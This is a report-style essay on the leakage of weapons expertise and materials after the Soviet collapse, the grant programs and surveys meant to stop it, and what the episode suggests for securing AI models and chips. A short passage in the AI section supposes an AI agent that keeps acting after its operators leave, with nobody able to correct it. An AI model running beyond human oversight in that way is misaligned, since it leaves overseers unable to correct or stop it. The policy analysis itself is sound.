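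It is less certain whether any of them reached North Korea later. According to IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles*, American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials concluded that some eventually did, bringing blueprints and advice. The missile that North Korea tested successfully in June 2016 appears to use the engine and many design features of a Makeyev submarine missile. Schiller (2019) studied launches, photographs and designs in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* and also thought that Russian engineers had probably helped in person.

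John Pike, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, was more cautious, saying in the Los Angeles Times article *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* that the paper trail had ended eight years earlier. A similar engine could also have come from smuggled hardware or drawings. Some Russian engineers probably helped in person, but nobody has published their names or shown what they did.

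Reports that Russia stopped a group of nuclear physicists on their way to North Korea are much weaker. Some accounts place the arrests at Khabarovsk airport, which reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko and Iran

In 2011 the IAEA reported that an outside expert had given Iran important technical help with work relevant to a nuclear weapon. Other sources identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at Chelyabinsk-70. Danilenko denied helping Iran's nuclear program. According to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, he also said his work at the laboratory had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

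Danilenko's long career there makes the second denial hard to accept without more detail, but it does not prove what he did for Iran. He is also a poor example of the usual story of the unpaid scientist. He left the laboratory in 1989, before the Soviet collapse, and the later American programs would not have covered him because they dealt only with people still employed at their institutes.

### Missile guidance parts for Iraq

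The strongest physical evidence is the missile guidance instruments found in Iraq. *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (Orlov and Potter, 1998) traced them to a plant in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that dismantled submarine missiles under arms control agreements. In 1995 a Palestinian-Jordanian middleman, Wi'am Gharbiya, arranged to buy 80 sets of the instruments there. He promised the suppliers $120,000, or about $1,500 for each missile's set. An Iraqi missile centre had agreed to pay him $3.9 million for instruments of this kind and other missile technology.

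The shipments left through Sheremetyevo airport labelled as "micromotors". They included 240 gyroscopes, which sense a missile's rotation, and 240 accelerometers, which measure changes in its speed. Jordan seized 120 of each in November 1995. The next month Iraqi divers, directed by United Nations inspectors, pulled 33 gyroscopes and 26 accelerometers out of the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped them. The remaining 87 gyroscopes and 94 accelerometers are missing, enough for about 30 missiles at three of each per missile.

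Russia at first denied that the parts were Russian, although many had serial numbers in Cyrillic. It later opened a criminal case but dropped it in 1998 on the grounds that the plant had been selling scrap metal. The buyers had samples tested at a Moscow factory before shipment, so they evidently did not think they were buying scrap.

Iraq also wanted expertise. In November 1994 its missile specialists toured Russian firms and signed dozens of preliminary agreements for engines, production equipment and training. One firm was to send experts to Baghdad to check the machinery and teach Iraqis to use it. *Iraq Sought Russian Arms Technology* (Hoffman, 1998) reports that another firm, the engine maker Energomash, said it had never met the Iraqis. Most of the items in these agreements apparently never arrived. There is strong evidence that parts were sold, but the transfer of skills was mostly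 only planned.

There is less evidence about biological weapons experts, although their knowledge may have been easier to use because a buyer did not need scarce material like plutonium. Iran reportedly offered some of them up to $5,000 a month. Russian scientists told reporters that at least five colleagues had accepted work in Iran, but most of those approached refused.

### How the science centres worked

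The main response was to pay weapons scientists to work on something other than weapons. In 1992 the United States, the European Community and Japan each agreed to contribute about $25 million to finance an International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A second center followed in Kyiv.

Russian politics delayed the Moscow centre by more than a year. Nationalists in parliament saw it as a way for the West to steal Russian science, and scientists in the weapons laboratories expected a Moscow bureaucracy to absorb the money. President Yeltsin launched the centre by decree in December 1993. During the delay, American weapons laboratories signed research contracts directly with their Russian counterparts, and Livermore sent about $1 million to Chelyabinsk-70.

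The centres were for people who had developed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Teams of scientists proposed civilian research projects, usually lasting one or two years. In Washington, several agencies jointly reviewed each proposal, looking for projects that would reduce the risk of proliferation and employ as many senior weapons scientists as possible. The countries funding the centres then had to agree on which projects to support. The Moscow and Kyiv centres had different rules about how many weapons experts a team needed.

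The centres paid participants directly and free of Russian tax, so institute managers could not take a share. They also bought equipment. The Moscow centre's grants paid $400 to $700 a month, and even $400 was more than a full year's wages at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1996. By 1999 about 17,800 scientists were receiving its grants.

Most of the work was part-time, and the scientists kept their existing jobs. The program could start quickly because nobody had to move or found a company, and the scientists stayed among colleagues and security officers who would notice a sudden trip to Tehran. But they could also spend part of the week on a Western grant and the rest on Russian warheads.

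### The search for commercial jobs

Grants run out, so the United States also tried to create permanent civilian jobs. The Defense Department worked on converting weapons factories. The Energy Department started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994 to pair weapons institutes with American laboratories and companies. In 1998 it started the Nuclear Cities Initiative to bring employers to the closed cities. Minatom was planning to shrink its weapons complex, and Russian officials said they needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs.

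The Defense Department chose American partners by its usual rule, which favoured the lowest bidder, and some of the winners had no experience of Russia or of converting factories. Russian institutes that had expected high-technology work got projects to make simple consumer goods. One scientist compared it to asking the designers at Los Alamos to make baby diapers, according to *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, an Arms Control Association article by the political scientist Sharon Weiner.

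The Nuclear Cities Initiative did little better. In its first two years it employed about 370 people, mostly part-time. That was roughly 1 percent of the number Russia wanted. Only one of its eight commercial projects had created any jobs. GAO found that the most successful business in the closed cities was an American computer company in Sarov, the former Arzamas-16. The company had received no help from the US government and employed about 100 former weapons scientists full-time, at up to three times their old pay.

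### What the auditors objected to

In 1999 GAO reported that only 37 percent of the $63.5 million spent on Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. The rest stayed in the United States, mostly at the Energy Department's own laboratories. The Jamestown Foundation noted at the time that institute overheads and taxes then took a considerable part of what reached Russia. In 2001 GAO found that the Nuclear Cities Initiative had also spent most of its money in the United States, $11.2 million of $15.9 million.

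Energy Department officials replied that these were start-up costs, which would fall as companies took over from the laboratories. That defence was fair for the two-year-old program, which was working in a depressed economy, but less convincing for the older one, which had been running for more than four years when GAO examined it.

Some programs asked applicants to list their weapons skills on a short form and made little effort to check the answers. Institutes had reason to exaggerate, because a project with more weapons experts was more likely to win money and equipment. Weiner estimated that at least half of the American programs' resources went to people with no relevant skills. About half of the Nuclear Cities projects were not meant to employ weapons scientists and paid for items such as medical equipment and school exchanges. The Energy Department argued that improving the towns would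 attract investors, but none of the company officials GAO interviewed agreed.

**How long the jobs lasted.** The science centres and Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention could report that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of experts, meaning that these people had worked on a project. Weiner found that the number of new jobs never exceeded a few thousand, and that neither program kept good records of how many lasted. Schweitzer conceded much of this. In 1992 nearly everyone had expected the Russian economy to recover within a few years and absorb the scientists. When it did not, many projects ended when their first grant ran out.

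The programs may have supported weapons work. Russian officials told GAO that most of the scientists paid by the Nuclear Cities Initiative were still working on weapons and drawing a Russian salary. GAO warned in 1999 that one program might have given Russian scientists information with military uses. Defenders of the programs answered that Russia would continue this research anyway, and that joint projects let Americans into laboratories they had never seen. Anne Harrington of the State Department made this case for the biological institutes.

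The last objection was stronger in 2001 than in 1996. When Chelyabinsk-70 was five months behind on wages, a designer with a government job could be as desperate as one without, and it was reasonable to try to keep him in the laboratory. Once the Russian state was paying its nuclear workers regularly, grants to people with secure weapons jobs did much less to prevent them from going abroad.

### Why so few left

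Weiner credits the programs with keeping some institutes going in the worst years, and blames their failure to create jobs mainly on the three American departments that ran them. But the grants cannot explain why so few scientists left in 1992 and 1993, because the Moscow centre had not yet opened.

Few Russians wanted to leave their families for a foreign country, even for much higher pay. Schweitzer found that most scientists in sensitive laboratories were loyal to Russia and to their institutes and would not deal with unknown foreigners without official permission. The security services were weaker than before, but they still stopped 64 engineers at an airport. Parachini and colleagues concluded that such barriers had kept the number of cases low, and that a simple model of poor sellers and rich buyers left these barriers out.

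The grants probably mattered more between 1994 and 1998, when wages went unpaid for months and hopes of a quick recovery were fading. It is impossible to tell how much from the programs' own figures, because the programs counted the scientists who took Western money, not those who would otherwise have worked for Iran or North Korea. Researchers began asking the scientists about this only in later surveys.

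## What surveys and grant studies found about the scientists, 2001 to 2017

*Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) gave the first detailed statistics on how people in the weapons complex lived and whether they wanted to leave. Tikhonov was a Russian sociologist who specialized in migration. He could work in places that Western scholars could not enter (RFE/RL 2001).

### Tikhonov's survey of the closed cities

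The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, commissioned the study. Tikhonov surveyed workers in five closed nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, the warhead design centres once called Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. He also surveyed missile enterprises in three towns, including Miass, where North Korea had recruited engineers in 1992. The table gives the most comparable results from a summary of his findings, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001).

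| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported a decline since 1992 | 89% (living conditions) | 67% (economic conditions) |
| Wanted to leave | 14% (to work outside Russia) | 25% (to emigrate) |

More than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month. This figure somewhat exaggerates their poverty, because the rouble's collapse in August 1998 had reduced the dollar value of their wages. Their second jobs are better evidence of hardship.

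The nuclear workers had suffered more, but fewer of them wanted to leave. The missile towns were less isolated and less restricted, so their workers may have found it easier to imagine a life elsewhere. The difference may also come partly from the questions, since wanting to work abroad is not quite the same as wanting to emigrate.

At the missile enterprises, 21 percent of respondents said they would work in another country's military complex. One person in the nuclear cities did not much care who the employer was, saying "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing."

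These answers alarmed Western readers, but the report's introduction gave little evidence that people were acting on them. It listed only one known attempt by a large group to leave, the one from Miass, and no concrete evidence of any other emigration. It also mentioned unconfirmed reports from mid-2000 that three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban.

Later researchers described Tikhonov's sample as limited, so his percentages may not hold for the whole complex. Because he did not set out to compare people who had received Western grants with people who had not, his figures also cannot show whether the grants made any difference.

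### Ball and Gerber's sample

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber made that comparison in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). The US State Department paid for their survey to find out whether the Moscow science centre's grants to former weapons scientists were working.

Gerber and Ball (2008) describe the method in full in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*. They had hoped to interview people in the closed weapons institutes, but Minatom would not let them in, so they settled for 20 "open" institutes and university departments in physics, chemistry and biology. These did civilian research and sometimes military work, but had never formally belonged to the military complex. All had received some money from the science centre and were near large cities where a Russian polling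 firm had interviewers.

The firm interviewed 602 scientists between November 2002 and January 2003 and paid each of them $10. It drew names at random from the centre's lists of grant holders and rejected applicants, and from personnel records for scientists who had never applied. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. Grant holders were more common in the sample than among Russian scientists in general, so Gerber and Ball gave grant holders' answers less weight. About 40 percent of the weighted sample had received a foreign grant.

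Only 52 of the scientists the interviewers contacted (7.4 percent) refused to take part. Interviewers also had to replace 130 people who were working abroad or somewhere else far away, and another 83 who no longer worked at the institute. This gap is more serious because the survey missed many of the scientists who had already shown that they were willing to move.

In 2004 Ball and Gerber gained access to 11 closed biological institutes, where they collected another 600 interviews. The institutes insisted that their own employees ask the questions, and a scientist might well hesitate to tell a colleague that he would consider a job in Iran. Gerber and Ball left these interviews out of their 2008 analysis, although the answers on professional attitudes closely resembled those from the open institutes.

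### One scientist in five

About 21 percent of the scientists said they would consider working in their own field in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture that Ball gave in December 2004. Such a job could have involved weapons, but the respondents had not agreed to build any.

Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons research were as willing as those who had not. This suggests that the same may be true in the closed institutes, but the evidence is limited because the respondents worked in open ones. The abstract of the 2005 article calls the respondents "WMD scientists" (experts on weapons of mass destruction), but only some of them were.

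In the same interviews, 71 percent agreed that scientists have a duty to serve Russia's interests, and 62 percent thought that those who do military work abroad harm the country. But a third agreed that a scientist has the right to work on military projects for any country he chooses. Half thought that in a society where money rules everything, it is unrealistic to expect scientists to worry about how clients use their results. Younger scientists felt less bound by such duties, which fits their greater willingness to move.

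Grants made the largest difference that Ball reported. Among scientists with a Western grant, 12 percent would consider one of the four countries, compared with 25 percent of those without. The gap is too large to be a likely product of chance in a sample of this size. If 40 percent of scientists had a foreign grant, the two groups together give:

(0.40 × 12%) + (0.60 × 25%) ≈ 20%

This matches the survey's overall result and sets an upper limit on the grants' effect. Even if the grants caused the whole gap, they lowered the share of willing scientists only from 25 to about 20 percent, because most scientists did not have a grant.

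### Why willingness is a poor guide to behaviour

Telling an interviewer that one would consider a job abroad is easier than taking one, which means leaving home and getting past the security services. If a fifth of the 30,000 to 75,000 weapons scientists in GAO's estimate had been willing to go, there would have been 6,000 to 15,000 potential recruits, but the known attempts involve dozens of people.

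The survey could also have missed some scientists who were willing to help foreign weapons programs. The interviews took place at the institutes, and a few of the scientists who refused to take part said they feared breaking secrecy rules. Anyone already advising a foreign weapons program would have had a strong reason to lie.

The answers are more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how many people will leave. If young men outside Moscow are more willing to leave than older women in the capital, that helps a program with little money decide where to spend it. Even this comparison is reliable only if the groups were equally frank.

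### Whether the grants caused the difference

Ball concluded that "the programs work", but her comparison doesn't prove this, because the science centre didn't award grants at random. Reviewers chose the projects, and the scientists who won grants had probably written better proposals, spoken better English or known more people in the West. Such scientists also had better job prospects there, and so less reason to consider working for North Korea. They might have given the same answers without a grant.

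Researchers can adjust for age, sex and city, but not for qualities nobody measured. Comparing grant recipients with rejected applicants partly addresses this problem, because both groups wanted Western money. But rejected applicants were only 12 percent of the sample, and Ball's lecture combined them with scientists who had never applied.

The interviewers also told respondents that they were evaluating Western aid. Scientists who were grateful for a grant might have understated their interest in Iran, and those hoping for one might have exaggerated it.

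Ball and Gerber had one good piece of evidence for their view. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a February 2005 conference paper with the same title as Ball's lecture, reported that grants from Russian foundations did not make scientists less willing to work in these countries. If winning a grant were merely a sign of ability, scientists with Russian grants should have been less willing too. But Russian grants were usually small, and more than three-quarters of the scientists had received one, so they did not single out the most able or those with Western contacts. The result makes it more likely that Western grants had some effect, but it does not show that they caused the whole gap.

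If the grants had an effect, it was probably not by making scientists feel more responsible for their work. In 2001, Gerber and Ball held four group discussions with physicists who had received money from the Moscow centre. Two of the groups flatly rejected the idea that scientists are responsible for how others use their results, and one compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever clients will pay for.

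### George Soros's $500 grants

A private program gives much better evidence of cause and effect. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support former Soviet scientists. His foundation wanted to pay them quickly and had no time to review proposals, so it offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist who had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988. Applicants also had to state that they would spend most of 1993 on research, had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and had not worked abroad for more than three months that year. The foundation gave out the money within four months of announcing the program.

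The economist Ina Ganguli used the publication rule to measure the grants' effects. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) reports more than 28,000 recipients, or about $14 million at $500 each. The detailed figures below come from a 2011 draft of the paper.

Most of the people in her study were basic researchers who published openly, not weapons scientists. Many worked at the Academy of Sciences, and few would have known how to build a warhead.

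Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the cut-off, because recipients as a whole had published more than other scientists to begin with, the same problem as in Ball and Gerber's survey. For example, two physicists in Moscow might each have published two articles in 1992 and one earlier. The physicist whose earlier article appeared in 1988 would qualify for the grant, while the one whose article appeared in 1987 would not. Nobody in 1987 could have known that a rule written in 1993 would count articles only from 1988. Scientists on either side of the cut-off should therefore be alike on average in talent, ambition and contacts, and if their careers later diverge, the grant is the likely reason.

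Ganguli's comparison is imperfect because many eligible scientists never applied and matching names across databases led to some errors. In her data, 26 percent of scientists just above the cut-off received a grant, as did 11 percent of those just below it, so she had to scale up the difference in results between the two groups.

The averages for the two groups show how the scaling works. Between 1998 and 2002, 55.4 percent of the scientists just above the cut-off were still publishing, compared with 49.5 percent of those just below. The gap is 5.9 percentage points, but only 14.8 more scientists in every hundred had received a grant. If the grants explain the whole gap, the effect on each person whose grant depended on the rule is:

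5.9 ÷ 14.8 ≈ 0.40, or 40 percentage points

Ganguli's full estimate is 41 points. It uses 2,602 scientists and allows for trends on either side of the cut-off. The table gives her main results. A dagger (†) marks effects that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level and may be due to chance.

| Outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of a grant | Effect outside Moscow | Effect in Moscow |
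|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.7† |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9† | +3.6† | +1.4† |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points† | +38 points | −54 points† |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | +62 points† | −5 points† |
| Moved abroad after 1993 | 10% | −12 points† | +4 points† | −32 points |

The grants roughly doubled the number of articles that scientists near the cut-off published in the first four years. By Ganguli's rough calculation, Soros paid about $100 for each additional article. As a check, she repeated the analysis for scientists with four articles, who all qualified whether their first appeared in 1987 or 1988. She found no jump in their later output, which is consistent with the grant having caused the original jump.

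The money also kept people in science outside Moscow. It made no clear difference in Moscow itself, probably because $500 bought less there and scientists could more easily find another grant or a job in business.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Dividing by 14.8 percent multiplies any error in the original gap by almost seven, and a gap of 5.9 points between two groups of a few hundred people could be due to chance. A second method, which followed the same scientists over time, gave a more conservative estimate. Scientists who were eligible for a grant, including those who never applied, published about 20 percent more per year than those who had just missed the cut-off.

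### The grants and emigration

A cash grant could help a scientist stay at home by giving him money to live on, or help him emigrate by covering a visa and a plane ticket. Ganguli found no clear effect on emigration overall, but she estimated that in Moscow a grant lowered the share of scientists who moved abroad by 32 percentage points.

The estimated 32-point fall in emigration is hard to take at face value, because only about 10 percent of the scientists just below the cut-off moved abroad. A fall that large is possible only if the scientists whose grants depended on the cut-off rule were much more likely to leave than their colleagues. Ganguli's second method also found no significant effect on emigration. For both reasons, the Moscow result is weak evidence that the grants kept people in the country.

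The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of about 2,000 research teams led by the best-published scientists. Ganguli compared the leaders with similar scientists whose scores were slightly too low to qualify. The team grants increased the leaders' publications by about 8 percent but also raised the share who emigrated by nearly six percentage points. Ganguli suggested that the money kept leaders productive, which made it easier for them to find a job abroad later.

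Her measure of emigration would usually miss scientists who went abroad to work on secret weapons programs. She counted a scientist as having moved if he published an article with a foreign address, and as having left science if he stopped publishing. Someone who joined a secret laboratory in Tehran would normally publish nothing, so he would be counted as having left science, along with former physicists who now sold computers.

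### Where the mobile scientists went

Many scientists left Russia in the 1990s, mainly for rich democracies. Ganguli (2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in that decade. *Who Leaves and Who Stays*, Ganguli's separate study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated were younger, more often men and more productive than those who stayed. In Ball and Gerber's survey, young men were also more willing than others to consider working in Iran or North Korea. Many of the people most inclined to move seem to have found better offers in the West.

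Mathematicians are the best-documented group. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse and that a large fraction settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran assembled data on who wrote each mathematics paper published over the previous 70 years and where they worked.

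Soviet censors had opened letters to and from foreign colleagues, and Soviet mathematicians had needed special permission to publish abroad. After decades of this isolation, they specialized in different fields from American mathematicians. When they arrived in the United States, some Americans faced many new competitors and others almost none, so Borjas and Doran could compare the two groups before and after 1992.

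The American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing altogether. The Soviet immigrants brought valuable ideas, but university posts and journal space had not grown to match. The immigrants' papers roughly made up for the lost American ones, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much.

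Students who studied under a Soviet immigrant went on to publish more than other students from the same university. This gain was smaller than the loss among students whose American advisers worked in the crowded fields.

For security, these harms were worth accepting if that kept experts away from hostile weapons programs. But Borjas and Doran did not study security, and an open job market helped warhead designers less than it helped mathematicians. A mathematician could show a university his published papers, but a designer's best work was secret, and his government had strong reasons to keep him at home.

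### Small payments and the known transfers

Ganguli's study gives good evidence that a small payment can change what scientists do when their wages have collapsed. A $500 grant kept some researchers outside Moscow publishing instead of dropping out, and the effect apparently lasted for years. It did much less to keep people in science in Moscow, where they had other ways to earn a living. Ball and Gerber's survey adds weaker evidence that Western money also made work in hostile states less attractive. Neither study followed weapons designers or shows that a grant stopped anyone from selling what he knew.

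The known transfers only partly fit these findings. The missile workers Tikhonov surveyed were more eager to leave than the nuclear workers, and the best-documented recruitment drive targeted missile engineers in one of the towns he surveyed, where hardship was clearly a motive. But late wages in the 1990s cannot explain why Vyacheslav Danilenko left his laboratory in 1989, and grants to scientists would not have stopped a plant from selling the missile parts that reached Iraq.

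The evidence is thinnest for biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology repeats a 1995 newspaper claim that Iran had made a "quantum leap forward" by hiring Russian experts. If true, this would be a far more serious transfer than anything the surveys could detect. Ball and Gerber could not use independent interviewers at the closed institutes where such experts worked.

The surveys measured willingness among many kinds of scientists, including young researchers whose skills were of little use to a weapons program, but a recruiter needs only a few experienced specialists. Even if Western grants caused the whole difference that Ball and Gerber found, about one scientist in five would still have considered working in a hostile state, and some of them may have had skills that Iran or North Korea lacked.

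## The Soviet collapse as a precedent for AI, 2023 to 2026

Most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons have the Manhattan Project or the arms race in mind. Applying the Soviet collapse to AI takes a different argument:

1. Custody of dangerous technology depends on working institutions that pay guards, keep records and punish theft.
2. A political or economic shock can break those institutions faster than anyone can rebuild custody.
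3. AI systems, along with the chips and people behind them, are dangerous enough for a lapse in custody to matter, or soon will be.
4. Therefore a crisis that a country could otherwise survive might leave its AI systems with people who misuse them, or running with nobody able to correct them.

### What the Soviet record supports

The Soviet collapse provides good evidence that custody depends on institutions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, cites the unpaid guards and power cuts. The contrast between warheads and loose uranium is more informative, because the same bankrupt state was responsible for both. The warheads stayed with a military organization that remained intact, while the research institutes lost the police surveillance they had relied on. The comparison is imperfect because warheads are also easier to count than uranium powder.

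The evidence is mixed on whether repairs can keep pace with a sudden loss of security. Thefts of weapon-grade uranium began within months of the dissolution, while repairs at the institutes took more than a decade. But the army, whose chain of command was intact, had collected its short-range nuclear weapons by May 1992. Security failed faster than it could be repaired mainly at sites that had never counted their material properly and had lost the police who guarded it.

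The known damage was also small, partly because thieves seldom found a genuine buyer, and a buyer would still have had to build a weapon. The argument about AI therefore depends on the unstated assumption that stolen systems would reach people able to use them. This is more plausible for a model, which runs on any suitable hardware, than for a jar of uranium powder.

The Soviet collapse cannot show how dangerous AI is. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, took such risks seriously but thought it uncertain whether they were real or hypothetical. They wrote in June 2025, and models have become much more capable since, so their doubt carries less weight now.

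The Soviet case also has no counterpart to an AI system that keeps running after its operators leave. Uranium in an abandoned store stays there until somebody takes it, whereas an AI agent connected to the internet could keep acting for as long as its data centre had power. The worry about uncorrected systems therefore rests entirely on evidence about AI.

### The odds of a breakdown

The argument shows at most that a breakdown could be dangerous. How much governments should spend preparing for one depends on how likely it is in the few countries that matter. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds. Nobody seems to have published AI-relevant odds of a state breakdown in either country.

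Nuclear history allows a very rough estimate. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons, counting Russia and the Soviet Union as one, have held them for just over 500 years in total. One of the nine has broken up, which gives a rate of about 0.2 percent a year for each country. For two countries over ten years, the chance of at least one break-up is then:

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent

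The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. The 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 percent, so the ten-year figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent. The calculation also treats the United States and China as average nuclear powers and counts only complete break-ups. A government that kept its borders but could no longer pay or police its laboratories would also count as a state breakdown, and including such cases would raise the estimate. Evidence about each country's budget, army and succession rules would be more useful than this average, but the estimate is high enough that planners shouldn't dismiss the possibility of a breakdown.

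Companies run most AI laboratories. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Companies fail much more often than states do. But when a company fails in a stable country, the police and courts still work, so the Soviet case is a weaker guide to what would follow.

### How AI policy writers use nuclear history

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in American policy. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

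The research literature draws on more of the history. The table gives an example from each of the four areas into which Hatz sorted her 43 works.

| Area | Nuclear precedent | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early years of a technology | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Secrecy will not keep rivals far behind, so safety work cannot wait until just before a breakthrough |
| Strategy between rivals | Mutual assured destruction | States may deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it |
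| International institutions | The IAEA | Some of its functions may carry over, but most writers doubt that a direct copy would work |
| Domestic safety rules | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that certain risks are below a set limit |

Each of these lessons assumes governments that can carry out what they decide. None of the 43 works, as Hatz describes them, takes the Soviet collapse as its main subject. The closest is a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Hatz may have missed something, since the search terms she lists include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but not "Nunn-Lugar" or "threat reduction", and her review dates from August 2025. Still, the subject is clearly rare. One likely reason is that the Soviet case is about losing control of an old technology,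 and people who write about AI mostly ask how to establish control over a new one.

Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing a problem, examples of approaches that failed, and precedents that make bold proposals easier to discuss. The Soviet collapse could provide all three for AI. Its concepts include insiders, inventories and tacit knowledge. One failure was at the Russian site where new equipment fell into disrepair within a few years because the Americans could not return. The collapse also set a precedent for a government paying to protect its former enemy's arsenal, an idea that Congress was reluctant to fund as late as November 1991.

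Using the Soviet case to make predictions about AI requires a closer match between the two. The argument that an outside rescue would work for AI because Nunn-Lugar worked in Russia holds only if the cases are similar in the ways that made Nunn-Lugar possible. Hatz also repeats earlier researchers' warning that history provides only one case and no way to see how it would have gone otherwise.

### Chips as fissile material

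*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the most direct comparison between nuclear materials and AI chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observe that states which secured uranium could enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons, and they argue that advanced AI chips now have similar importance. They want governments to track the chips reliably by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location features into the hardware. They also propose tighter security for model weights and technical measures to detect and stop malicious use, much as companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

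The plan would place chips in custody in the same sense as uranium. But it is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and it relies on governments to track them. If a state broke down, the agency that kept the inventory might no longer function. The Soviet plutonium reactors had the same weakness, since only the security service could check their output.

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear framework altogether, for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, while nuclear fission's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI's inputs are also harder to withhold than plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have moved advanced chips into China in large numbers and Chinese firms may in time make their own. Finally, the value of AI rises by degrees, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. They describe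 the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about hardware. He argues that verifying compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Uranium was smuggled too and was still worth guarding, so chip smuggling does not refute his argument.

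The objection to an export cartel also matters less here, because custody is meant only to stop thieves from taking a model out of a government's own laboratory, not to keep the rest of the world from building one.

However, Horowitz and Kahn also argue that losing control of a secret model adds little danger if openly available models are good enough for most criminal and military purposes. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. This does threaten the argument from the Soviet collapse, because Soviet uranium had no free substitute. How much a lapse in custody would matter therefore depends on how far the guarded models are ahead of the public ones at the time. A lead of a few months could be serious if the newest models can do something dangerous that the older ones cannot, and if defenders need those months to prepare.

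### Why helping a rival exposes secrets

If a breakdown did happen, another country that wanted to help might find it hard. In his study, Ding found that whether countries share safety technology depends on how complex it is and how much they trust each other. Sharing complex technology takes close cooperation between technical specialists, and each side may reveal things it wants to keep secret.

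The American experience in Russia fits this pattern well. Nobody had to learn a secret to supply armoured blankets for warheads or to lay concrete blocks over the plutonium trenches at Mayak. But to set up an accounting system on a processing line, a specialist has to know what material passes through the line, how much, and where it is lost, and those figures can also be used to work out how much bomb material the plant can produce. Direct contact between American and Russian laboratories helped, but in 2001 Russia was still keeping the Americans out of most of the weapons buildings that needed better security.

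An outside team protecting a model would run into the same problem. It would need to know which machines held copies, who could log in and how files moved between them, and a spy would want the same information. Some safety techniques also make models more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons raise another difficulty because they involve sensitive national security information.

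The usual counterexample is permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that a country would be glad to see its competitors use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), however, warns that technical help could advance Chinese AI and suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting.

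That advice may be sensible in a stable period, but it would help little in an emergency. Shared procedures for reporting incidents would not stop an unpaid engineer from copying a model. Help that reveals the fewest secrets also tends to do the least to prevent theft, unless the problem is as simple as unpaid wages or an unpaid electricity bill.

Cryptography might ease the dilemma. Lawfare describes methods that would let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result was correct, without showing the data. This could confirm that a data centre had followed a rule, but it would not fix the data centre's security, and it would work only while somebody kept the system running.

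### What made Nunn-Lugar possible

The Nunn-Lugar program had a willing recipient, a solvent donor, years to act and physical items to secure. A similar effort for AI would lack some of these in most scenarios.

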